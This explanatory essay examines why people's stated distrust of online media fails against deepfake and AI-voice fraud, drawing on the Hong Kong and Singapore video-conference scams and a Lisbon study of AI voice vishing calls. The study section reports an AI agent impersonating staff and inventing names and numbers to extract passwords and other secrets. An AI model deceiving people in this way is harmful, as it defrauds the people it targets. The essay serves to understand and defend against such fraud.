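# Why Stated Skepticism Fails to Protect People from Real-Time Synthetic Media

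## What it would take for doubt to protect someone

Many people say they distrust what they see and hear online, yet some of them still send money, change an opinion or approve work because of an AI-generated voice, video or text. A person can doubt a particular message and still act on it, and the puzzle is at what point the doubt stopped affecting the decision.

### Synthetic media, deepfakes and real time

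Synthetic media are video, images, speech or text that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic video or audio that shows a person doing or saying something they did not do or say. Other definitions are broader. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any video in which a deep-learning model generated the face or voice, even if it impersonates nobody. The European Union's AI Act also includes still images. Its definition (European Commission, *Article 3*) covers objects, places and events as well as people, so a fabricated photograph of a real building on fire would count.

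Synthetic media is "real-time" if a person encounters it during an exchange in which they are expected to respond, whether or not the media is generated at that moment. A voice agent (software that listens, composes a reply and speaks it) generates its side of a phone call live, as a chatbot does in text, and a face-swapping program redraws a caller's face as the caller moves. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) covers 17 face-swapping tools, many still imperfect but a few already good enough for convincing impersonation in real time. A fraudster can also play recorded footage into a call and pass it off as live. That happened in a Hong Kong fraud of January 2024, in which the victim and the fraudster did not interact at all during the video meeting, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9* (2024), a written reply to a legislator.

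Someone who has doubts may expose a recording by asking an unexpected question, because a recording cannot answer it. But a live system may answer well, which leaves the person more confident than before.

### Kinds of doubt

General skepticism is a stated distrust of online or AI-made content as a whole, while specific suspicion is doubt about one particular message, caller or video. People can easily have the first without the second. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), a set of experiments on advisers with conflicts of interest, cites a finding from medicine that many patients accept that such conflicts might sway doctors in general, but few can imagine it of their own doctor. Similarly, someone who distrusts the internet may not doubt a familiar voice on the phone. Even a known fake, meaning an item the person says they believe is synthetic, may still influence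 them, because information can keep affecting judgment after a person learns that it is false. Psychologists call this continued influence.

Warnings differ in the same way. A generic warning alerts people that fakes exist without identifying any. A specific warning identifies a particular item as fake. A disclosure label identifies content as made by AI, but that content may still be true.

### Belief, liking and action

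It also matters what doubt is supposed to protect. Synthetic media can change what someone believes about a fact, how much they like a person or policy, or what they do. An effect on one of these is poor evidence about the others.

In the last of their three experiments, Wegmann and colleagues showed 365 Americans a seven-minute lesson about viruses. Some saw the original recording, and others saw versions with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. The flaws in the synthetic versions made viewers rate the lesson as less credible, yet viewers learned about as much from it, judging by a knowledge test before and after. The lesson was accurate, so learning from it did no harm, but a researcher who had collected only the credibility ratings might have concluded that distrust had kept viewers from absorbing the content.

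A fake can also change how much people like someone, even when they doubt it. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies that had appeared by April 2024. In one experiment, a fabricated video lowered viewers' opinion of a politician even though they did not find the video credible. The reviewers found no study that observed real-life behavior. Several studies asked people whether they had shared a deepfake and later discovered the hoax, but that question misses every fake that nobody noticed.

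### The four steps

Take a made-up case. A woman who tells every pollster that she trusts nothing online gets a call in her son's voice. He has crashed a car, he says, and needs money within the hour. Her doubt protects her only if it gets through four steps:

1. It arises, and on the right item.
2. It survives the exchange.
3. It changes her judgment about who is calling.
4. It changes what she does.

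General skepticism does little to help her with the opening step, because it doesn't help her tell this call from the many genuine ones. If she doubted every call equally, she would also hang up on her real son. Researchers therefore separate discrimination, how well a person tells real items from fake ones, from response bias, a person's tendency to answer "fake" (or "real") regardless of the item. Someone can become much more likely to say "fake" without getting any better at spotting fakes.

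Suppose she does feel uneasy at the first sentence. Her unease has to last until the moment of payment, while the voice cries, apologizes and mentions the dog by name. The caller chooses each of these details to counter her doubt.

Her judgment then has to shift, perhaps by a lot. Let *p* be the probability she puts on the call being fake, *L* the money she would lose to a fraud, and *H* the harm, in her own eyes, of abandoning a son who really is in trouble. Her expected loss from paying is *pL* and the expected harm from refusing is (1 − *p*)*H*, so paying seems better as long as *p* is below *H*/(*H* + *L*). If abandoning her son seems four times as bad as losing the money, that threshold is 0.8. She can therefore think the call is probably fake and still reasonably pay, given her own values. A third option, the callback, changes this calculation. It means contacting the supposed sender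 through a channel already known to be theirs, which takes a few minutes. A caller who insists on the money within the hour is trying to make her feel she can't spare those minutes.

People can fail to act even on a settled judgment. The most instructive evidence comes from Sah and colleagues, although it has nothing to do with AI. Their first experiment paired strangers in Pittsburgh as adviser and chooser. The adviser recommended one of two die rolls, and the chooser could see the full list of prizes for both. Roll A was plainly better; 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers would win a prize only if the chooser took roll B. When these advisers kept quiet about their interest, 42% of choosers took B. When the rules made them disclose it in writing on the form they handed to the chooser, 76% took B.

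The disclosure had produced doubt. Among choosers whose adviser recommended B, agreement that the adviser had put their interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale, and choosers generally still rated A's prizes as more attractive. They took B while the adviser watched, and reported more pressure to help and more discomfort at saying no. In a second experiment, with better prizes at stake, the share taking B rose from 30% without disclosure to 75% with it. These results may not carry over to fraud, because the choosers gave up only a few dollars in vouchers, and a fraudster does not turn his advice into a request for a favor by disclosing his interest. But the experiments show that people can distrust advice, know which option is better, and still pick the worse one because somebody is watching.

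Each step depends on the one before, so losses compound. If doubt gets through each step 80% of the time, it gets through all four only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Each fraud, experiment and law discussed below tests one or more of these steps. Experimenters who tell viewers that a video is fake supply the doubt, then test whether it changes the viewers' judgment. A rule that delays a bank transfer affects the act itself, whatever the customer believes.

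### Why survey answers are weak evidence about conduct

Survey answers mostly record general skepticism, and psychologists have long known that attitudes and intentions only partly carry over into behavior. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of untreated people but was ahead of only about 64% in behavior, where 50% would mean no effect.

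Even the smaller figure may overstate the effect of intentions on behavior. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports that the same meta-analysis included 15 further experiments that had barely changed intentions. Behavior in those experiments still rose by 0.20, so some of the change must have come from something other than intentions. The paper also identifies stability over time as the most consistent factor in whether people act on their intentions. In one study, the correlation between intention and behavior was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed steady and 0.27 among those whose intentions wavered. This is a problem for someone who resolves in advance to be careful on the phone, because a skilled caller tries to make that resolve waver.

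Most of this research concerns exercise, diet and the like, but computer security shows a similar gap, perhaps a wider one. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found that training improved attitudes and knowledge by 1.02 standard deviations. For behavior the estimate was 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the data are compatible with no effect. According to a summary on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, 33 of the studies measured behavior, and some of those relied on self-reports.

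Some people presumably also say they are skeptical because they want to appear careful. It can be embarrassing to tell an interviewer that you believe whatever you see on your phone.

Surveys also ask people to predict their behavior when they are not in the situation. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, asked one group of people whether they would unlock their phone and let an experimenter read their browser's search history, and 27% said they would. When experimenters made the request to another group in person, 92% handed over access. A similar gap appeared with searches of bags, and it persisted in a more representative sample when the researchers paid people for accurate predictions. The payment gave people a reason to set aside how their answer looked, yet their forecasts were still wrong, which suggests they failed to imagine the pressure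 of being asked. The experimenters were real and had a harmless purpose, so complying was not a mistake in the way that paying a fraudster is. But the study does undermine people's forecasts of their own compliance, and "I would never fall for that" is the same kind of forecast, made without the pressure of someone waiting for an answer.

### What a live exchange adds

A fake video in a news feed shows everyone the same few seconds of footage, while in a live exchange the attacker can fit each reply to the victim. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI-assisted fraud, sorts the means of producing false trust into five groups: a cloned voice or face, signs of institutional rank, details specific to the victim's situation, other apparent participants who go along with the request, and false signs of where a message came from. These groups explain how a person may notice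 something odd about a face and then dismiss the doubt because the caller gets a project name right. The paper puts people's overall accuracy at spotting fakes at about 55.5%, slightly above chance. It also argues that accuracy probably drops further under time pressure and strong emotion, which is a reasonable guess, though the paper doesn't measure it.

Time pressure works by leaving people no chance to turn their doubts into questions. In The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, Tyler Chan Chi-wing, a senior inspector in the Hong Kong police, describes fraudsters who claim to be swamped and leave the meeting right after giving instructions, so that victims never ask for clarification. Chan adds that fraudsters like to pose as supervisors because subordinates generally do not interrupt their bosses.

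Chan's second point raises a problem that better detection alone would not fix, which is that the caller may be genuine. An employee who demands proof of identity from a real finance director is in effect accusing the director of being an impostor, and both will remember it. The die-roll experiments suggest ways to ease this kind of pressure. In the third experiment, 75% of choosers took the worse roll when advisers disclosed their interest in person. That fell to 53% when a note from the experimenters disclosed it and choosers understood that the adviser would not know they knew. Sah and colleagues found that pressure also fell when choosers could decide in private or change their minds later. People on a live call about an urgent payment tend to have neither option.

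One response is to direct the doubt at the request instead of the person making it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) proposes judging an exchange by what the speaker is trying to do, and one of its tests is whether the speaker has the authority to make the request. An employee can ask that about a transfer without questioning whether the caller's face is real, and the question is also fair to put to a real director. The paper applies its proposal to a fake chief executive asking for a wire transfer, but leaves open whether such signs reliably separate deceptive calls from honest ones. Software can help people become suspicious, but they still have to do the awkward work of checking. The German research organization Fraunhofer has built a detector that displays the likelihood of a deepfake during a video call. Fraunhofer's *A real time warning system for fake videoconferences*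 quotes its lead researcher, Martin Steinebach, as saying that the participant must then still ask specific questions or call back on a different channel.

### Partial protection

The claim that stated skepticism fails to protect people still has to be tested, and failure comes in degrees. If 40 of every 100 people pay a fake caller without a warning, and 20 of every 100 pay after one, the warning halves the number of victims, but a fifth of the people who heard it still lose money. A verdict that the warning "worked" or "didn't work" would leave out one of these results.

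A comparison with unwarned people is essential because some people refuse for reasons unrelated to doubt, such as being busy, disliking the boss, or having an empty account. Counting every refusal as a success for skepticism would make it look far more protective than it is. Real frauds reach the police only when somebody has paid, so relying on reported cases would understate how well skepticism protects people.

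## The Hong Kong and Singapore fake video conferences

### The Arup fraud

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, the British engineering and design firm, received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. The email mentioned a secret transaction, and he correctly suspected that it was phishing. Then he joined a group video call and put his doubts aside because the other people on it looked and sounded like colleagues he recognized. *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call*, a CNN story by Chen and Magramo, attributes this account to Hong Kong police.

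The Standard reported that the employee was invited to an encrypted meeting with four to six staff. The supposed chief financial officer spent most of it giving investment instructions, told the employee to send money to several accounts, and ended the meeting in a hurry. Within a week the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local accounts. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Police received the report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press.

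Arup's name came out in May. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*, quotes a spokesperson who confirmed the fake voices and images and said that the company's internal systems were intact. The fraudsters didn't need to break into them because they had persuaded someone who could authorize payments. He authorized 15 transfers, and his initial suspicion could have returned at any of them.

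### A recording that passed for a meeting

Retellings often get the call wrong. In *The $25 Million Deepfake Video Call*, a blog post from the security vendor Trustword, the fake colleagues answer the employee's questions. This was impossible because the conference was a recording, as Hong Kong's security secretary, Tang Ping-keung, told the legislature in June 2024. Police had told reporters the same thing in February, so the correct information was publicly available.

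An answered question is a different kind of evidence from a familiar face, because someone who replies sensibly to a question about last week's budget meeting probably attended it. The Arup employee got no such answers. He was persuaded by the setting of a live meeting, with an appointment, a group of colleagues on screen, and a boss who seemed to be needed elsewhere, though none of it was generated live. According to the Hong Kong Government, the fraudster left the meeting on a pretext and then continued with payment instructions by instant message, so the only real exchange was in writing, where a person can improvise answers without having to fake a face or a voice.

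In reply, Tang repeats police advice to ask a caller to turn their head, test them through conversation, and verify a request for money by phone. The advice is sound, but the first two measures are harder to use because, as police had already noted, people are reluctant to interrupt a boss.

The same reply describes a fraud from 20 May 2024, three days after Prakash's article named Arup. A staff member of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be a chief financial officer in the UK, joined a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes, and by the end of it had lost nearly HK$4 million of the company's money. Police believe the fraudster played altered public footage during the call. By then the Arup story had been in the international press for over three months. It is unknown whether the employee had read about it, but the publicity either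 did not reach them or did not prevent the fraud.

### Two conferences in Singapore

Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes how a finance director in Singapore received a WhatsApp message on 24 March 2025 from someone posing as his company's chief financial officer. The message told him to join a video conference about restructuring the regional business and to deal with a partner at a law firm. The supposed lawyer phoned him, stressed confidentiality and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. The fraudsters then brought the conference forward to 25 March, and he joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of the chief executive, among others. On 26 March he sent over US$499,000.

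On 27 March the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million, nearly three times what he had already sent. He realized what was happening and did not pay. He alerted his bank, which alerted the police, and by the next day police in Singapore and Hong Kong had frozen all the money he had sent. The police do not explain what made him suspicious. One possible reason is that a new demand makes people reconsider in a way that another installment of an agreed plan does not, which might be why the Arup employee kept paying.

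The 2026 case was more elaborate. The fraudsters seem to have picked business people who had dealt with government officials before. One victim received a WhatsApp message with a photograph of Wong Hong Kuan, Singapore's Secretary to the Cabinet, inviting him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email asked for urgent funding because of the situation in the Straits of Hormuz, and a forged letter of guarantee promised that the government would repay him within 15 business days. He signed a non-disclosure agreement, attended a Zoom conference, and then transferred at least S$4.9 million in several payments. He later became suspicious and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet on 14 May, the day the Singapore Police Force published the case in its *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026).

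Police then obtained footage of the conference. It showed the president, the prime minister, foreign officials and people billed as representatives of firms such as BlackRock. A series of officials gave a briefing, and a deepfake of the prime minister closed the meeting by acknowledging the victim's attendance, a simple way to make a recording feel like a conversation. Someone posing as a lawyer contacted the victim afterwards about the money.

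The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists three flaws in the footage. The speech did not match the speakers' lips, all of it came through one account instead of each participant's own, and the background looked distorted, with the Zoom logo partly hidden.

The police had an advantage over the victim in spotting the video's flaws, because they knew it was fake and could replay it. In a real meeting, people blame the connection when lips and sound don't match, and blurred backgrounds are ordinary on video calls. There were better clues outside the video. The email came from an address at proton.me, a public email service, and a government was asking a private person for an urgent loan. Police advise that Singapore officials never ask anyone to transfer money over a call or an email, and people can apply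 that rule without judging the video. The police issued an alert about this type of fraud on 6 May, but the advisory gives no dates for the victim's payments, so he may have sent the money before then.

A third Singapore fraud involved no staged conference. On 9 April 2026 a chief executive took a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman of the firm's headquarters, who put him in charge of an acquisition. He told his chief financial officer to arrange the funding, and the company sent US$36.3 million between 13 and 17 April, according to Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier III Joint Two Month Crackdown on Transnational Scams* (2026). That is about US$10 million more than Arup lost. International Business Times UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) reports that the chief executive discovered the fraud only when he checked on the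 supposed acquisition. Apparent rank and a plausible project can evidently achieve much of what a roomful of deepfakes did at Arup. The chief financial officer's instruction came from his real boss, so a callback to that boss would have confirmed it.

### When the face on the call is live

In other frauds, the person on the screen responds to the victim. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance and investment fraud that had taken more than US$46 million from men across Asia. According to CTV News' *Deepfake romance scam raked in US$46 million from men across Asia*, it typically began with a text message, supposedly from an attractive woman who had added the wrong number. Members worked from a training manual with instructions to learn the victim's view of the world so they could build a persona to suit him, invent past hardships to deepen his trust, and then describe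 a shared future, with travel plans, that would lead him to invest. The investments went to a fake cryptocurrency platform.

Video calls convinced the men that the woman they thought they were dating was real. Dark Reading's *Hong Kong Crime Ring Swindles Victims Out of $46M* (2024) reports that the fraudsters used deepfake software to alter their faces and voices in real time on these calls. Police told reporters that the ring kept a performance board and that its top earner had made US$266,000 the previous month, according to RTHK's *Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance* (2024).

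By 2026 some scam operations had a separate job for video calls. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes recruitment advertisements in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos for people to handle around a hundred live video calls a day while software alters their faces. Other workers do the texting, and the bosses bring in one of these "AI models" when a victim asks for a video call. Malwarebytes sells scam detection, and the advertisements show what bosses want from recruits but not how often the calls succeed. Even so, they suggest that the operations plan for cautious victims, who are likely to ask for a video call. A victim who tests the caller with an unexpected question gets a good answer because a quick-witted person is responding.

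### Why the call seemed to settle it

The Arup employee doubted the email until a meeting with his apparent colleagues seemed to confirm it. But he had reached the meeting through the email, so whoever wrote the email also supplied the evidence he used to check it. The romance victims likewise relied on evidence from the people deceiving them when they asked to see the woman's face.

Suppose the employee thought it 90% likely that the email was a fraud, which is odds of 9 to 1. If he believed a fraudster had a one in a thousand chance of being able to produce a meeting full of his colleagues, seeing that meeting should lower the odds to 0.009 to 1, a less than 1% chance of fraud. If he believed the chance was one in two, the odds should fall only to 4.5 to 1, and fraud would still be 82% likely. Both figures assume that a real chief financial officer would certainly have produced a real meeting.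 With the same initial suspicion and the same evidence, he should pay in the first case and refuse in the second. For most of the history of video calls, one in a thousand would have been a high estimate. His mistake may therefore have been not knowing what a fraudster could stage, more than trusting people too readily.

Seeing several familiar faces on a call compounds the error. A fraudster who can fake one colleague can probably fake four, so four faces should count as little more evidence that the call is real than one. If each face instead had an independent one-in-ten chance of being fake, the chance that all four were fake would be one in ten thousand.

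People also tend to go along with a group. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants matched the lengths of lines after a group of Asch's accomplices had all given the same wrong answer aloud. They repeated the group's answer on about a third of those trials, although people judging alone almost never made the mistake. When one accomplice gave the right answer, participants went along with the group only about a quarter as often. A fraudster who controls everyone else on a call can make sure that nobody dissents. The comparison with Arup is imperfect, because Asch's participants could see that the group was wrong and the employee could not.

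### Truth-default theory

The most developed account of why people believe liars is truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014. He holds that people ordinarily believe what others tell them and usually don't consider that they might be deceived. Certain triggers can change this: an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from a third party. If the triggers are strong enough, the person becomes suspicious and looks for evidence. Someone who finds enough evidence concludes that the other person is lying, and someone who doesn't may stay suspicious or go back to believing.

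The second threshold is the relevant one in the Arup case. The employee suspected phishing, so he was no longer believing by default. He then looked at the evidence, found it reassuring and went back to believing.

Levine's support comes from several kinds of study. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the judgments of more than 24,000 people in 2006 and found that they classified 54% of messages correctly, which breaks down into 61% of truths and only 47% of lies. People lean toward belief even when a researcher has asked them to look for lies. Outside the laboratory that lean pays off. If 99 of every 100 messages are true, someone with Bond and DePaulo's hit rates is right about 61% of the time, and someone who believes everything is right 99% of the time. Levine's case therefore depends on lies being fairly rare, and in a 2010 survey of 1,000 Americans that he co-wrote, about 60% of respondents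 reported no lies in the previous day. (A survey that asks people how much they lie has an obvious weakness.)

In a 2002 study, Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had found out about a lie someone had told them. Most had learned from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often well after the lie, and only about 2% had relied solely on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time. This makes the non-disclosure agreements in both Singapore frauds look shrewder, because they cut the victim off from other people, the best source of correction, and left him to judge by the faces on the screen. A conversation with someone outside the fraud finally exposed both the Arup case and the 2026 case.

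Chris Street, a psychologist, disputes the theory, arguing that people have no default. He thinks they make an informed guess from context, and they guess "true" because most statements are. He would therefore expect people who think lies are common to guess "lie" more often. Both accounts fit the Arup case, so it can't decide between them. Another possible explanation for compliance is that the victim never stopped doubting but could not refuse a superior, like the choosers in the die-roll experiments who took advice they distrusted. The police account of the Arup case suggests otherwise, because the employee reportedly believed that everyone on the call was real. In terms of the four steps, he doubted the right item but stopped doubting it during the exchange.

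### How much money is involved

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893,346,472 (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all reported losses.

| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses from that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
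| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, the category closest to the Arup case, criminals pose as an executive or business partner to get a company to send money. Only 135 complaints of this kind mentioned AI, but their losses averaged about $224,000. Victims of "distress" calls, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, reported losing a little over $5 million in total.

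Losses to live synthetic deception could be well below or well above the FBI's $893 million figure. The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that mentions AI, including those about text, images and fake profiles as well as calls. A complaint about a sham "AI trading" scheme would presumably count even if the fraudsters used no synthetic media. But a victim who never realized that a voice was synthetic has no reason to mention AI. The FBI makes this point about investment fraud, where total losses exceeded $8 billion.

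Hong Kong's figures have the same problem at a smaller scale. Police there recorded 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026 and no deepfake-related scams, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). This is some evidence that such scams remain rare in the city. But police can count a case only if somebody recognizes the deepfake, and the romance ring had run for about a year before police received intelligence about it. Police keep no separate count of blackmail cases involving AI because they treat AI as a tool, not a type of crime, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ11* (2026).

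### Who is missing from the accounts

Almost everything known about these frauds comes from victims, through the police. A victim who has sent away a large sum of an employer's money has reasons to say that he was suspicious at first and that the fakes were superb. The Singapore conference is the best documented case because police have the footage, and the fakes in it turned out to be flawed.

People whose doubt protected them hardly appear in public accounts, which focus on the employee who paid. The Standard reported that the Arup fraudsters had also told other employees to attend the meeting and had approached Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls.

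This is more misleading than it might seem. If fraudsters approached 1,000 employees, half became suspicious, and 10 of the suspicious ones paid along with 100 of the others, suspicion would have cut the risk of paying from 20% to 2%. Yet the police would meet ten people who had doubts and paid anyway, and a reporter who interviewed those ten would conclude that doubt is useless. These numbers are invented, and doubt might protect people far less in reality, but data on victims alone can't show how much it does.

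Refusals occasionally make the news. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive, suspicious of a caller who sounded like the company's chief executive, asked for the title of a book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up.

Tests that count everybody are more informative. Wong (2026), in *Number of phishing cases drops in Hong Kong*, reported on a phishing simulation across hundreds of Hong Kong organizations in which more than one in eight employees clicked on a malicious link, and nearly half of those submitted personal data. Roughly 6% of employees therefore gave away data, although some of the rest may never have opened the email. Clicking a link is also a much less serious act than wiring HK$200 million, and an email, unlike a live call, does not require an immediate answer.

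## An AI phone caller and four levels of warning

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues at the University of Lisbon studied vishing (voice phishing), the use of phone calls to trick people out of passwords and other secrets. They gave 240 people warnings of different strengths, then had an AI voice agent telephone them, and counted both those who gave information away and those who did not. The team later published the work as *Sounds Vishy* (2025).

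The agent ran on a language model from late 2023. It was often slow to reply and sometimes talked over people, so its success rates reflect early AI callers. The comparison between warnings is probably less dated.

### Three calls to a secretary

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant played the secretary of an invented company, Innovatech Solutions, and had a page of company information to consult during the calls. Some of it was public, such as the address and annual revenue, but the direct phone numbers of senior staff and the secretary's password and Social Security number were secret.

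Each participant took three calls, in random order. In two, the agent asked only for public information, once as a courier with a package and once as a company interested in a partnership. In the other call, it asked for a secret. A third of the participants heard from the supposed chief executive of a partner firm, who urgently needed their boss's direct number. Another third heard from "IT support", which asked for the password, and the rest from "human resources", which asked for the Social Security number. The participants did not know that the callers were machines or that one of the calls was a scam.

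The researchers ran the study four times, with 60 new people and a stronger warning each time. The paper gives the number of disclosures for the weakest and strongest warnings, and the numbers for the two in between come from its breakdown of failed attacks.

| Level | What participants learned beforehand | Gave the secret | Refused | Put the caller off | Gave false data or hit a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
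| 1 | Be professional | 46 (77%) | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | Also: don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | Also: examples, including direct phone numbers, Social Security numbers and passwords | 23 (38%) | 25 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | A new video: be careful, because phone fraudsters have already targeted Innovatech | 20 (33%) | 25 | 15 | 0 |

Even the strongest of these is a generic warning.

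### What each warning changed

The warnings cut disclosures by more than half, but a third of the most strongly warned people still gave the secret away. Most of the improvement came from the first two increases in warning level. When people were also told that fraudsters had already targeted the company, only three fewer disclosed the secret, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of 60.

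After the vague advice at level 2, about as many people refused outright as before, but many more put the caller off. After the list at level 3, refusals rose from 5 to 25.

Requests for the chief executive's phone number show why a list of examples might help. At level 1, 18 of the 20 people the agent asked for the number gave it away, and at level 2, 17 of 20 did. That fell to 8 of 20 once the researchers named direct phone numbers as an example of sensitive information. For passwords, which everyone knows are secret, the vague advice alone cut disclosures from 14 to 8, and the list reduced them only to 7. These are small groups, but the pattern makes sense. People who have agreed to protect sensitive information still have to recognize it, and they may not realize that a boss's phone number counts.

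A warning that helps the person on the phone may do much less for their employer. Suppose a fraudster calls five strongly warned employees, each with a one-in-three chance of disclosing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one discloses is about 87%. Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that a successful attack costs about $0.50 when the victim had no warning and $1.16 when the victim had the strongest one. Even the higher cost is much less than a company password is worth to a thief.

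The warnings also affected harmless calls. In the later rounds, some secretaries refused to give the would-be business partner public financial information, or sent the caller to a colleague. The paper doesn't count these cases, so it is unclear how much of the fall in disclosures came from secretaries getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and how much from their being quicker to refuse anyone. A later study of AI voices, which Abertay University describes in *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, found that warnings made listeners more cautious but no better at telling the voices apart.

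### Putting the caller off

Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 did so without refusing. They said they weren't authorized to share it and either offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked the caller to email the company's general address.

Deferral has a big advantage over confrontation because the secretary never has to decide whether the caller is genuine, let alone say so. It also does little harm when the caller is honest. The mother in the made-up case had to be 80% sure of fraud before refusing made sense, but asking for an email delays a real HR officer by only a few minutes. If that inconvenience is a hundredth as bad as leaking the number to a thief, then by the same formula deferring is the better choice whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1%.

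Figueiredo and colleagues overstate what these people did when they describe it as starting a callback procedure. A secretary who asks for an email lets the caller choose the next step, and the Arup fraud began with an email. Calling the IT department on the number in the company directory would have shown whether the caller was genuine. Deferral may also work less well against a determined criminal than it did against the agent, which tended to hang up when people deferred. A person might have pleaded, threatened to complain to the boss, or called back during the lunch break, hoping to reach someone else.

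Asking questions worked less reliably, since the agent could always produce an answer. It invented a full name and email address when asked for them, and a phone number when asked for one to verify the call. One participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, and the agent made up a name and a history of meetings. The participant recognized the fraud because they had the correct name on the page in front of them, and ended the call.

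Longer calls succeeded less often. The fraudulent calls lasted 109 seconds on average and the successful ones 92, which puts the unsuccessful ones at about 127. In the researchers' statistical model, every extra half minute or so halved the odds of success. They suggest that people who stay on the line have more chances to notice something wrong. That may be true, but the agent also ended a call once it had what it asked for, so success itself made calls shorter. The agent also tended to interrupt people who were spelling out a password, which forced them to repeat it and made those calls more likely to fail. These data are therefore not a reason to keep a fraudster talking.

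### Why so many people answered

The high disclosure rates may result from the combined pressure of the secretary's duty to be helpful, the caller's plausible role, and the seemingly urgent request. The experiment gives stronger evidence for some of these pressures than for others.

The duty to help has the best support. Secretaries whose only instruction was to be professional gave up the secret 77% of the time. When the researchers asked participants what had motivated them to share or withhold information, the most common answer, from 35%, was that they had "felt somewhat obliged or interested". This evidence is limited because the option combined obligation with interest, and the question covered all three calls. One participant who worked for an IT company wrote that the company never gives out the chief executive's direct number over the phone. This person gave it out in the experiment,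 but commented, "I wasn't sure I did the right thing."

The warnings may have worked by changing that duty. Some of those who refused cited company policy or protocol, and a rule lets a secretary say no politely without implying anything about the caller. If so, level 3 made refusing part of the job without necessarily making people more suspicious of the voice on the line. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the same instructions included both a rule and a reason for suspicion.

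The evidence that a plausible role matters is only a correlation. People who rated the caller as more credible were more likely to have disclosed the secret, but they gave their ratings after the calls, when anyone who had handed over a password had a motive to remember the caller as convincing. No comparison group received an implausible caller. The researchers didn't vary time pressure either, so the best evidence that it matters is that people who stalled kept the secret.

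Passing for human seems to have mattered less than one might expect. After revealing that the callers were machines, the researchers asked the 240 participants when they had begun to suspect it. Of these, 56% said immediately and another 26% said after a few exchanges, a total of 197 people. The other 43 suspected later or never, so at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed a secret reported suspecting an AI early in the conversation.

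Those answers deserve some caution, because people who have just learned a secret tend to feel that they knew it all along. Even if most of the answers are accurate, suspecting that a caller is a machine is different from suspecting fraud, since many honest companies use automated callers. These participants may have doubted the voice when they needed to doubt the request.

### Is a role-play good evidence?

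Participants had nothing to lose by giving away an invented password, and the game's stated purpose was to help callers, which probably pushed the disclosure rates up. Figueiredo and colleagues warn against applying the rates directly to the real world. The comparison between levels is more reliable because all four groups played the same game. Still, the people who issued the warnings had also set the task, so some participants may have just been following instructions. This makes the experiment a decent model of workplace policy, where employees also follow instructions, but a poor model of a private person relying on their own wariness.

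Before the current generation of AI voices, Huahong Tu and colleagues made ten kinds of scam call to 3,000 members of a university who did not know about the study (*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, 2019). A faked caller ID significantly increased the chance that people would reveal their Social Security number. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that people often comply with scam calls even while expressing suspicion.

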